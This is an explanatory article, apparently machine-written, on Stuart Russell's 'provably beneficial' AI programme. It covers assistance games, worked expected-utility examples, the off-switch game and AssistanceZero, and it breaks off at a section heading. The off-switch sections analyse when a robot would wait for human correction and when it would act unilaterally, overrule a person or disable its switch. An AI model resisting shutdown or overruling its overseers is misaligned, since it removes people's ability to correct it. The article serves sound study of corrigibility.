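# What "provably beneficial" means for AI systems and how it relates to accounts of human welfare

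## What the phrase claims and where it comes from

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a machine is "provably beneficial" if someone can prove that, under stated assumptions, people can expect to be better off with it than without it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has led a research programme with that aim since 2016. The term still describes a goal rather than a class of products, and Russell (2019) calls it "an aspiration rather than a promise" in *Human Compatible*, his book for general readers.

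"Provably" is the easier half of the phrase, because mathematicians agree on what a proof is and can check one line by line. "Beneficial" is not a mathematical term, so someone has to choose a formal substitute for it before proving anything, and much of the difficulty is in making that choice.

### From Wiener to Berkeley

The worry behind the programme predates it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, then discussed higher-stakes uses of machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, he wrote, may bankrupt its owner by making unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it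 as consolation money for the death of his son.

Wiener warned that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people cannot step in, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Russell agrees but doubts that anyone can meet this requirement. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that outside the laboratory there is "very little chance that we can specify our objectives completely and correctly".

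Most of AI assumes that people can specify the right objective for a machine. Russell calls this the standard model: people fix an objective, put it into the machine, and the machine optimises it. A route-finder minimises a quantity such as travel time. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a sum of numerical rewards. Control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way. This approach works well as long as the objective includes everything that matters. Russell's favourite example of an incomplete objective is a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat, because its objective covers nutritional value but not sentimental value.

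In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the standard model, which he himself had taught, "a mistake" despite its achievements. In the talk slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) noted that the first three editions of his textbook give the machine its objective, while the fourth treats the objective as a hidden quantity that the machine has to infer.

The phrase took a few years to settle. In an essay for Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", and asked for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) used "beneficial" more loosely, for research that maximises the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. In August 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch a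 centre led by Russell (CHAI, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn* reported his view that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster" and that robots should learn from people instead.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) says its goal is to turn AI research as a whole "towards provably beneficial systems". CHAI adds in its mission statement that the work must draw on the social sciences, "because the meaning of beneficial depends on properties of humans", which means that computer science alone cannot settle what would count as success.

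### Their objectives and ours

Russell reaches his definition of "beneficial" by changing one pronoun. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, an essay by Russell, has the three steps in order:

1. Humans are intelligent to the extent that we can expect our actions to achieve our objectives.
2. Machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives.
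3. Machines are beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives.

The second line is the standard model, and Russell thinks the field went wrong by copying it from the first. People may pursue their own ends, but a machine has none until somebody supplies them.

In the third line, "to the extent" makes benefit a matter of degree. "Expect" makes it a matter of probability, so a beneficial machine can still do harm through bad luck. "Our objectives" leaves open whether those objectives are good, or good for us.

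Russell turns the definition into three principles for researchers and developers, which he does not intend as laws for a machine to follow. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

In Russell's January 2017 slides, also titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, the machine maximises the realisation of "human values". By the 2019 talk and the book, Russell had replaced "values" with "preferences". He explains the change in *Human Compatible*. Economists and AI researchers use "value" for the desirability of anything, "from pizza to paradise", but in ordinary speech values are what people consult in a moral dilemma, so audiences kept asking whose values he was going to put into the machine. He answered that he would put in nobody's,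 and that the machine should learn, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer.

Russell uses "preference" in a correspondingly broad sense, to cover everything a person cares about, however far in the future. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a future life the reader might lead, and then saying which is better or that it makes no difference.

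### The theorem Russell wanted

The 2017 slides also contain the plan of work, which is to define a formal problem, F, assume that the robot solves F arbitrarily well, and then prove that the human is better off with the robot. The final step, in Russell's words, is to "move the theoretical framework gradually towards reality".

Russell assumes a perfect solver, optimistic as that looks, because he wants a problem for which more competence is safe. Under the standard model, competence makes a badly chosen objective more dangerous, as with Wiener's factory. His approach also avoids a task he regards as hopeless, which is to take a highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it. If that were the task, he writes, "we would be toast". The designer's job is instead to pick F, and Russell and his colleagues picked the assistance game, a two-player game in which human and machine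 share the human's payoff but only the human knows what it is.

Researchers are still working on this. *AssistanceZero* (2025) offers better techniques for solving assistance games, in the hope that they might one day replace the dominant way of training AI assistants. In that method, people rate a system's answers and the system learns to earn high ratings, which the paper argues creates incentives to deceive the raters.

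### "Better off" in numbers

Proving that someone is better off requires a quantity that increases when they are. Decision theory provides one, and the choice of a morning drink can illustrate how.

Suppose a woman ranks coffee above tea and tea above no drink at all. Those rankings are preferences. A utility function puts numbers on them: say 1 for coffee, her best outcome, and 0 for no drink, her worst. To place tea, offer her a choice between tea for certain and a gamble that yields coffee with probability p and otherwise nothing. If she is indifferent when p is 0.6, tea has utility 0.6. The expected utility of an action is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

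EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

If her coffee machine works seven times in ten, trying for coffee has an expected utility of 0.7, and she would rather try than settle for tea. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

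Suppose the coffee machine has been repaired and she has a robot that does not know her tastes. The robot starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to her possible preferences before observing anything. It assigns a 70 per cent probability to her being the coffee drinker just described and 30 per cent to her being a tea drinker, with utility 1 for tea and 0.2 for coffee. (Averaging over the two cases assumes that both use the same scale.) Bringing coffee has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and bringing tea has 0.72. Asking her first always gets the right drink, less 0.05 for the bother of being asked, which gives 0.95. If she made the right drink herself, the utility would be 0.9, because the effort would subtract 0.1.

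So compared with having no robot, a robot that guesses leaves her worse off in expectation, while one that asks leaves her better off whichever kind of drinker she is.

If only the prior changes, to 95 per cent coffee, guessing coffee scores 0.96 and asking still scores 0.95, so the optimal robot stops asking. Under that prior, guessing still has a higher expected score than the 0.9 she would get alone, but she gets only 0.2 if she is in fact a tea drinker.

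### Four things a definition has to settle

The word "beneficial" hides several choices, and every theorem about benefit has to make them.

A beneficial system has to benefit someone in particular. In *Human Compatible*, Russell accepts a "recipient-specific notion of benefit", in which the machine serves humans and not, in his example, cockroaches. Other animals count to the extent that people care about them. The simplest assistance game includes only one human.

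Proving that an AI system is beneficial requires a measure of benefit. Russell uses the satisfaction of preferences, which he defines more technically in *If We Succeed* as preferences "among lotteries over complete futures". *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) also defines benefit formally, but says an interaction with an AI system helps a person if it enlarges their real freedoms or advances the goals that make up their idea of a good life. A robot that did everything for its owner might satisfy her preferences for years while reducing what she could do for herself. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether satisfying a person's preferences is enough to make their life go well.

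"Better off" is a comparison, so it needs a baseline. Russell's baseline is the same person without the robot. In the drinks example that baseline is worth 0.9, and the robot that asks does better. If the alternative were a vending machine with two buttons, worth 0.98 to her, the same robot would not make her better off. A theorem might also show only that the robot does no harm, rather than that it improves things. One result that Russell cites is that a robot solving an assistance game has "non-negative value" to humans, but a robot that does nothing also meets that standard. *Beneficent Intelligence* treats "no worse" as the minimum for a permissible interaction and "better" as the mark of real assistance.

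The non-negative value result also depends on assumptions about the robot's prior. As the tea drinker example shows, it matters which possible preferences the prior gives any probability and how strongly it favors the wrong ones. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from a version of the game in which the human and the robot both know the prior, and each knows that the other knows it.

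The strength of the conclusion also varies. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell describes a case in which the human's expected reward is higher with the robot available, whatever the human's actual reward function is. He calls the assumptions behind this result "reasonable (if not strictly true)". *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses reward averaged over a distribution of possible preferences, an average that can be high while a few people do badly.

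### Safe, obedient, aligned

Three neighbouring words often stand in for "beneficial", and none of them means the same.

A safe machine does no serious harm, but it may also help nobody, like a robot kept in a cupboard. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) lists restricted systems and constraints on a smart system separately from value alignment, the approach Russell went on to develop.

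An obedient machine does what people tell it to do, even when, like King Midas, they ask for something that will harm them. Wiener doubted that a capable machine could be fully obedient, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

An aligned machine has an objective that matches the person's own. Benefit, however, depends on what happens to the person, so an aligned machine that is bad at its job may benefit no one.

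### From a theorem to acting rightly

Suppose that Russell gets his theorem. It would show that a machine of a certain design raises a certain quantity for a certain person. People who hear that a machine is "provably beneficial" are likely to take away much more, perhaps that it does people good, or even that it does the right thing. Getting from the theorem to that last claim takes an argument with five steps:

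- **A.** The machine maximises the expected satisfaction of the preferences it infers.
- **B.** The preferences it infers are the ones the person really has.
- **C.** Satisfying those preferences makes the person's life go well.
- **D.** Benefits to individuals combine into benefit for all.
- **E.** Producing the most benefit is right.

If all five hold, the machine acts rightly.

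## The assistance game: serving preferences the machine does not know

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized step A of that argument as a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. Russell, one of the paper's four authors, now calls it an assistance game.

The older name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, the technique they wanted to improve. In it, a machine watches a person act and infers the person's purposes, assuming that the actions serve those purposes about as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in having a robot do this and then pursue whatever purposes it finds. The first is that the robot would adopt the purposes as its own, so after watching people in the morning it would try to get coffee for itself instead of for them. That flaw is easy to fix by giving the robot the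 permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever the reward turns out to depend on.

The other flaw, which takes more work to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning treats the human as something to observe, which leaves no room for teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the first cup is undrinkable. The assistance game allows for this by making the human a player.

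### The rules

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) illustrate the definition with a small cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A woman wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato), but she cannot tell the robot which. At each step, she and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both score 1 if they make the meal she wants and 0 otherwise.

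In general, an assistance game consists of the following:

- **S**, the set of states the world can be in. Here a state is a list of the ingredients prepared so far.
- **Aᴴ** and **Aᴿ**, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- **T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)**, the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state and both players' actions.
- **Θ**, the set of preferences the human might have. Her actual preferences are one member of this set, θ, which only she observes and which stays fixed throughout the game. Here θ is either "sandwich" or "soup".
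- **R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)**, the reward at each step. It depends on θ, and both players get the same number.
- **P₀(s₀, θ)**, the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and preferences. Both players know it.
- **γ**, a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward that comes t steps into the game counts for γᵗ of its face value.

Chance draws a starting state and a θ from the prior and reveals θ to the human alone. At each step the players see the state, act, and see what the other did. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for choosing actions. The human's policy can use θ and everything that has happened so far, while the robot's can use only what has happened. In particular, the robot's policy does not take past rewards as an input, so the robot cannot work out θ by looking at its own score. The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

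J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The expectation averages over the values of θ in the prior and over any chance events during the game. An optimal pair maximizes J.

A robot that plays its part in an optimal pair satisfies step A by construction, because it maximises only the human's expected reward. Since the two share that reward, and both do better if the robot finds out what she wants, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Nobody has to program either behaviour as a separate goal. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but employees have interests of their own. The robot in the assistance game has none, so the only difficulty is that it does not fully know her preferences.

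Researchers have since varied the rules of the game. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* mentions versions in which the human is imperfectly rational or does not know her own preferences. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues' *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) covers games with several humans, who may gain by misleading the robot about what they want.

### What the robot has to remember

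Suppose the robot initially gives sandwich and soup equal probability, and then the woman prepares a tomato. The sandwich has no tomato in it, so a robot that assumes she is acting sensibly can now be sure she wants soup. It uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how likely her action would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The resulting probabilities are the robot's belief about θ.

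Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot can forget everything else because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. An earlier move can matter because it changed the world, which the robot can see, or because it revealed something about θ, which the belief already records. The human can keep track of the belief too, because she knows the prior and has seen every move the robot has seen.

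Cooperative games are usually much harder to solve than the assistance game. If each player kept receiving private information, each would have to reason about what the other had seen and might be thinking, and general algorithms for such games take time that grows doubly exponentially. The proof for the assistance game avoids this by introducing an imaginary coordinator who sees what the robot sees, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomato if you want soup". The human then applies the rule to what she wants. This turns the two-player game into a problem for one decision-maker with incomplete information, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which many algorithms exist. Each hidden state of the POMDP combines a world state and a θ, so there are |S|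 × |Θ| of them, and every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in the POMDP that earns the same reward.

The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. In the cooking game, the human has four actions and two possible preferences, which makes 4² = 16 rules. The robot also has four actions, so the coordinator has 64 options at every step. With ten possible preferences instead of two, it would have more than four million. Malik and colleagues reduce the options to the robot's four actions. Because the human knows everything relevant, their method can calculate her best reply to any plan the robot might follow without searching through all the rules. The method also works if she is not perfectly rational and only tends to choose better actions over worse ones.

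Even so, finding an exact solution is often infeasible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, studies a repeated game in which the human's preferences can differ from one round to the next. It presents efficient learning algorithms for both players that, in the long run, earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. For many real systems, then, "maximises" in step A will have to mean something weaker.

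The reduction to a single decision-maker also leaves a practical problem. It finds the best pair of policies for the human and the robot on the assumption that someone can set both in advance. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, engineers can program only the robot.

### Paperclips and staples

The paper's main example is small enough to solve by hand. A woman needs office supplies. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the prior treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, which ends the game.

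Working alone, she makes two of whichever she values more. The larger of θ and 1 − θ averages ¾ under this prior, so her expected reward is 2 × ¾ = 1.5.

If a robot is added that learns nothing from her move, it does best to act as though θ were ½, the average of its belief, because it will get no more information. Ninety of one item would then be worth 45, while fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot makes fifty of each. The expected total is 51.5.

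A robot that learns from her choice does better. Suppose she still acts as if she were alone and makes two paperclips. The robot infers that θ is above ½, and its average estimate of θ rises to ¾. Ninety paperclips from the robot are now worth 90 × ¾ = 67.5, and her own two are worth 2 × ¾ = 1.5, for an expected total of 69. By symmetry, the expected total is the same if she makes two staples.

She can do slightly better still by considering what the robot will infer from her choice. Russell works through the case of θ = 0.49 in his 2019 slides, counting the reward in dollars. Two staples are worth $1.02 to her and one of each is worth $1.00, so if she were alone she would make two staples. But the robot would respond by making 90 more staples, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes fifty of each, and the total is $51.00, about four dollars more, though her own two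 items are worth two cents less.

The same comparison shows when she should send this signal. One of each, followed by fifty of each, is always worth 51. Two paperclips followed by ninety are worth 92θ, which is more than 51 only if θ is above 51/92. Two staples followed by ninety are worth 92(1 − θ), which is more than 51 only if θ is below 41/92. So she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.446 and 0.554. The expected total is then

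(10/92) × 51 + 92 × (1 − (51/92)²) ≈ 5.54 + 63.73 = 69.27

where the first term covers the people in the middle interval and the second covers everyone else.

The robot doesn't need to know that she is teaching. A robot that expects her to act as if alone will take "one of each" to mean that θ is exactly ½. This estimate is usually slightly wrong, but it leads the robot to the right action. She can overdo the teaching, though. If she made one of each for every θ between ⅓ and ⅔, the expected total would fall to about 68.1, less than she gets by ignoring the robot's presence.

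| Situation | Expected reward | Gain over being alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 1.5 | n/a |
| Robot that learns nothing | 51.5 | 50 |
| Robot learns from a human who acts as if alone | 69 | 67.5 |
| Robot learns from a human who teaches | 69.27 | 67.77 |
| Robot that knows θ from the start | 69.28 | 67.78 |

In this game, one well-chosen move by the human is worth almost as much as handing over her preferences in full.

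Whether the robot makes her "better off" depends on which row is the baseline. If the baseline is the human alone, the test is very easy to pass. Nothing the robot can make here has negative value, so even a robot that ignored her and always made 90 paperclips would add 45 on average, and a theorem with this baseline would cover that robot too.

Compared with a robot that learns nothing, one that learns gives her 17.5 more on average when she acts as if alone, but it leaves one person in nine worse off. Those people have θ between 4/9 and 5/9, so they like both items about equally and would rather have fifty of each. Someone with θ = 0.51 gets 51.02 from the robot that learns nothing and 46.92 from the one that learns. If she teaches the robot instead, people near the middle can still do worse than with the robot that learns nothing, but never by more than about 0.11.

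### When the human teaches and when she doesn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the value of teaching in a simulation where a human steers a robot around a grid on which some areas are worth more than others. The robot then has to navigate alone from a random starting point. A human who acts as if alone goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that area is, whereas a human who is teaching also visits the other good area. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, robots with a teacher did better on every measure. They did best when they assumed the human was fairly competent but not perfect. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, and if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, too many different preferences could have produced it.

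A human who doesn't teach can leave the robot stuck with a wrong idea. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a block-building task. Call the two possible structures A and B. At a certain point, the only right move for A is to put a block at the side, while for B a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The human wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she acts as if alone reasons that someone who wants A would do this every time and someone who wants B would do it half the time. If it began with a 25 per cent probability of A, its belief in A rises to

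0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

This is still less than half, so the robot goes on to build B. Putting a block on top would not help her either. Whenever the robot starts with a probability of A below one third, she cannot stop it at this point from building the wrong structure, however rational it thinks she is.

The robot can resolve the ambiguity by considering why she chose that move over the alternative. If she wanted B and knew the robot was watching, she would have put the block on top, because a block at the side could suggest A. Since she put it at the side, she must want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which this reasoning lets the robot infer the goal in a single step, whatever its initial belief, and in which the resulting pair of policies is optimal for the whole game.

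### Why the robot's value cannot be negative

Russell credits the non-negative value result to the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The paper's main text doesn't state the result as a theorem, but it can be proved in a few lines from the definition of the game.

Write ∅ for the robot policy of never doing anything. The best the human can expect by herself is the largest value of J she can reach while the robot follows ∅:

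V(alone) = max over πᴴ of J(πᴴ, ∅)

The best that the two can expect together is the largest value of J over all pairs of policies:

V(together) = max over πᴴ and πᴿ of J(πᴴ, πᴿ)

The pairs in the second line include every pair in the first, because ∅ is one of the policies open to the robot. A maximum cannot fall when the set of options grows, so V(together) ≥ V(alone). The robot's value to her is the difference between the two, so it is at least zero.

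A robot that can always do nothing, and that correctly judges when to act, will not make matters worse on average. The short proof depends on several assumptions.

A robot has the policy ∅ in the required sense only if doing nothing is equivalent to not being there. A robot that costs money or blocks the hallway while idle doesn't have this policy.

The prior also has to be right, meaning that real people's preferences occur with the probabilities that P₀ gives them. J is an average over the prior, so if the prior is wrong, the robot maximises the wrong average, and the inequality need not hold for the right one. Russell's own condition concerns the "support and bias" of the prior. The support is the set of preferences to which the prior gives any probability. If someone's actual preferences lie outside it, no amount of evidence will lead the robot to them.

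Both players must also find and follow an optimal pair of policies. A guarantee of 63 per cent of the best possible reward would not be enough, because a human who could earn 90 per cent of it by herself might be better off without the robot. A variant of the proof requires less of the human. It takes her policy as fixed, however bad, and has the robot choose its best response. Doing nothing is still an option, so the robot can't lower the expected reward. But this holds only if the robot predicts her behaviour correctly and she behaves the same way whether or not it is there.

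Even when every assumption holds, the conclusion is about an average over possible people, and some of them may end up worse off. The paperclip game does not show this, because the robot in it cannot hurt anyone.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a second paper by the same four authors, gives an example in which the robot can do harm. It examines whether a robot would let people turn it off. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, because it is unlikely to achieve its objective once it is off. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

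The game has one decision for each player. The robot is considering an action, a, which is worth U to the human. Only she knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is to clear a cluttered desk. For eight people in ten, this is worth +10. The other two have left their papers in an order that matters, so for them it is worth −20. The robot can't tell which kind of person it is dealing with.

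| Robot's choice | Worth +10 (probability 0.8) | Worth −20 (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is the best choice here because a rational human stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm, so the robot keeps all of the gain and avoids all of the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot's belief about U. Its advantage over the next best choice equals the smaller of two numbers: the expected gain from the good cases (here 0.8 × 10 = 8) and the expected loss from the bad ones (0.2 × 20 = 4). Neither number can be negative. If the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad cases, both numbers are positive and waiting is strictly best.

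Similarly, decision theorists know that looking at free information before a choice cannot lower the expected value of the choice. The human's decision is free information because the robot learns from it whether U is positive. This is why her decision has to depend on U. If she flipped a coin, waiting would be worth half of 4, and the robot would do better to act.

Russell's slides give two theorems about this game. The first is that the robot has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off, and the second is that the robot is "provably beneficial". In the desk example, the second theorem means that the human can expect 8 with the robot and 0 without it.

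#### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of each choice for any belief the robot might have and any rate of human error. (The formula in their proof is the correct one. The theorem as printed has a wrong subscript.) Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of person she is. Waiting is then worth

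0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot waits only if 8 − 12e is more than 4, which requires e to be below one third.

The limit on e depends on how sure the robot is. If the probability of +10 rises from 0.8 to 0.99 and everything else stays the same, acting is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot then waits only if e is below 0.2/10.1, or about 0.02, so it no longer asks a human who is right 97 times out of 100.

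So the robot's incentive to defer weakens as it learns, and once it is certain of the human's preferences, the incentive remains only if the human never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes appropriate. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Because the car has good information about what it should do and the toddler lacks it, putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible. However, the same reasoning will lead a robot with misplaced confidence to overrule an adult who is right.

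They also analysed a subtler kind of mistake, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

where π is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The derivative dπ/dU measures how strongly her decision responds to what the action is worth to her. A correction is a case in which she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. The first is what it gains because her decisions carry information, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

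Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. If designers make it more uncertain than that, it becomes more likely to wait but worse at picking actions worth proposing. The loss is steeper when the robot has many actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a somewhat more realistic model, in which the human first communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate what she wants. With a fully rational human, the robot never disables its off switch. With a human of limited rationality, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain. A machine learning model that does not account for its uncertainty could therefore produce a robot that disables the switch.

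#### One person in five

The desk example also shows that a robot can be beneficial in expectation and still harm some people. A robot that clears the desk without asking has an expected value of 4, compared with 0 for no robot, so it makes people better off by the standard of the non-negative value result. But it harms one person in five, each by twice as much as it helps any of the others.

This doesn't matter with a rational human, because the optimal robot asks and nobody is harmed. It does matter when people make mistakes. If e is 0.4, waiting is worth 3.2, less than acting at once, so the optimal robot acts at once. Twenty per cent of people then lose 20. If the robot had waited, only 8 per cent would have, because most of the people with important papers would have stopped it. The robot chooses the option that harms more people because that option also gives more people their +10.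 It is still playing the game correctly, since maximising an expected total gives no special weight to avoiding harm.

### AssistanceZero

For several years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley took on a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

Their game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The human wants to build a particular house, and the assistant can't see the blueprint, which is θ in the definition. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block, and either player can move, place a block or break one. Each action that brings the structure closer to the blueprint earns both players a point, and each wrong placement or break loses them one.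 The assistant needs very little knowledge of the goal to help with some tasks, such as digging out a foundation, but a lot to help with the final decorations.

The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but it failed. An assistant that doesn't know the blueprint gets most of its early blocks wrong, so with PPO it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. An assistant with that reward may have an incentive to keep the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

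AssistanceZero, the algorithm they developed instead, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible future moves. Such a search requires knowing what happens after each move and how good the result is, and in an assistance game both depend on θ. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the human's next action and the probability of each kind of block at each place in the blueprint, then searches using those predictions as the robot's belief.

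With a simulated human, the best version of PPO built 7 per cent of the house and saved the human 9 of the 200 actions she would have taken alone. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent and saved her 42 actions.

#### The human model

Training an assistant this way requires a simulated human. The team compared several simulations, using recordings of five people who built houses in 18 sessions. Models that pursued the goal as well as possible finished 99 or 100 per cent of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for real people, and they predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and even the better ones had finished only about 40 per cent after ten minutes. The team chose a method called piKL, which searches for good moves but stays close to what the imitation model would do. It finished 75 per cent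 in ten minutes and predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation.

#### Comparison with other ways of training

The team then compared their assistant with two others based on how companies train language models. One learned to predict a human builder's next action, much as an autocomplete tool predicts the next line of code. The other started as a copy of the first and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. All three worked with the piKL human.

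| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | n/a |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rating-based method that the researchers hope to replace. They explain that it doesn't transfer easily to Minecraft, because more than half of an assistant's actions are movement and a rater would struggle to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. Their case against the method therefore rests on an argument about the incentives it creates, which this experiment didn't test.

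Sixteen people also tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and they did the other four in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human assistant. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest.

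This is evidence of benefit measured against the baseline in Russell's definition, the same person without the robot. The benefit is measured rather than proved, since the search is approximate and the human model is only roughly right. Real assistants also constantly face uncertainty about what a person wants and what counts as success, which the study removed by assigning each participant a blueprint to build.

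### Asking questions in words

Laidlaw and colleagues end by sketching how to train a language model the same way, with chat messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as θ. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues have since applied the assistance game to language models with a method that needs no training, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026).

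Their system, REVOIR, decides whether to ask the user a question or proceed with the task. It first has a language model generate several guesses about what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. These scored guesses are its belief about θ. It then simulates the answers a user might give to a possible question, estimates how much better it could do the task after hearing them, and subtracts the burden on the user of reading and answering. It asks the question if doing so is still better than acting at once. This is the same calculation as for the robot that didn't know whether to bring coffee or tea.

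On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a system that always asked. Language models played the users in these tests, so the figures measure how well the method deals with simulated people.

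In another test, which used ambiguous questions, users could easily correct a wrong answer. In this setting, REVOIR often calculated that asking a clarifying question would be no better than answering and waiting for a correction. General-purpose reasoning models, which did not explicitly calculate the value of asking a question, didn't adapt in this way. They asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

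## What is proved, and under which assumptions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved, for a game with two players and one decision, that a robot would let a rational human switch it off. People also use "provably" for other kinds of guarantees, so a reader can easily assume the wrong one.

### Four kinds of guarantee

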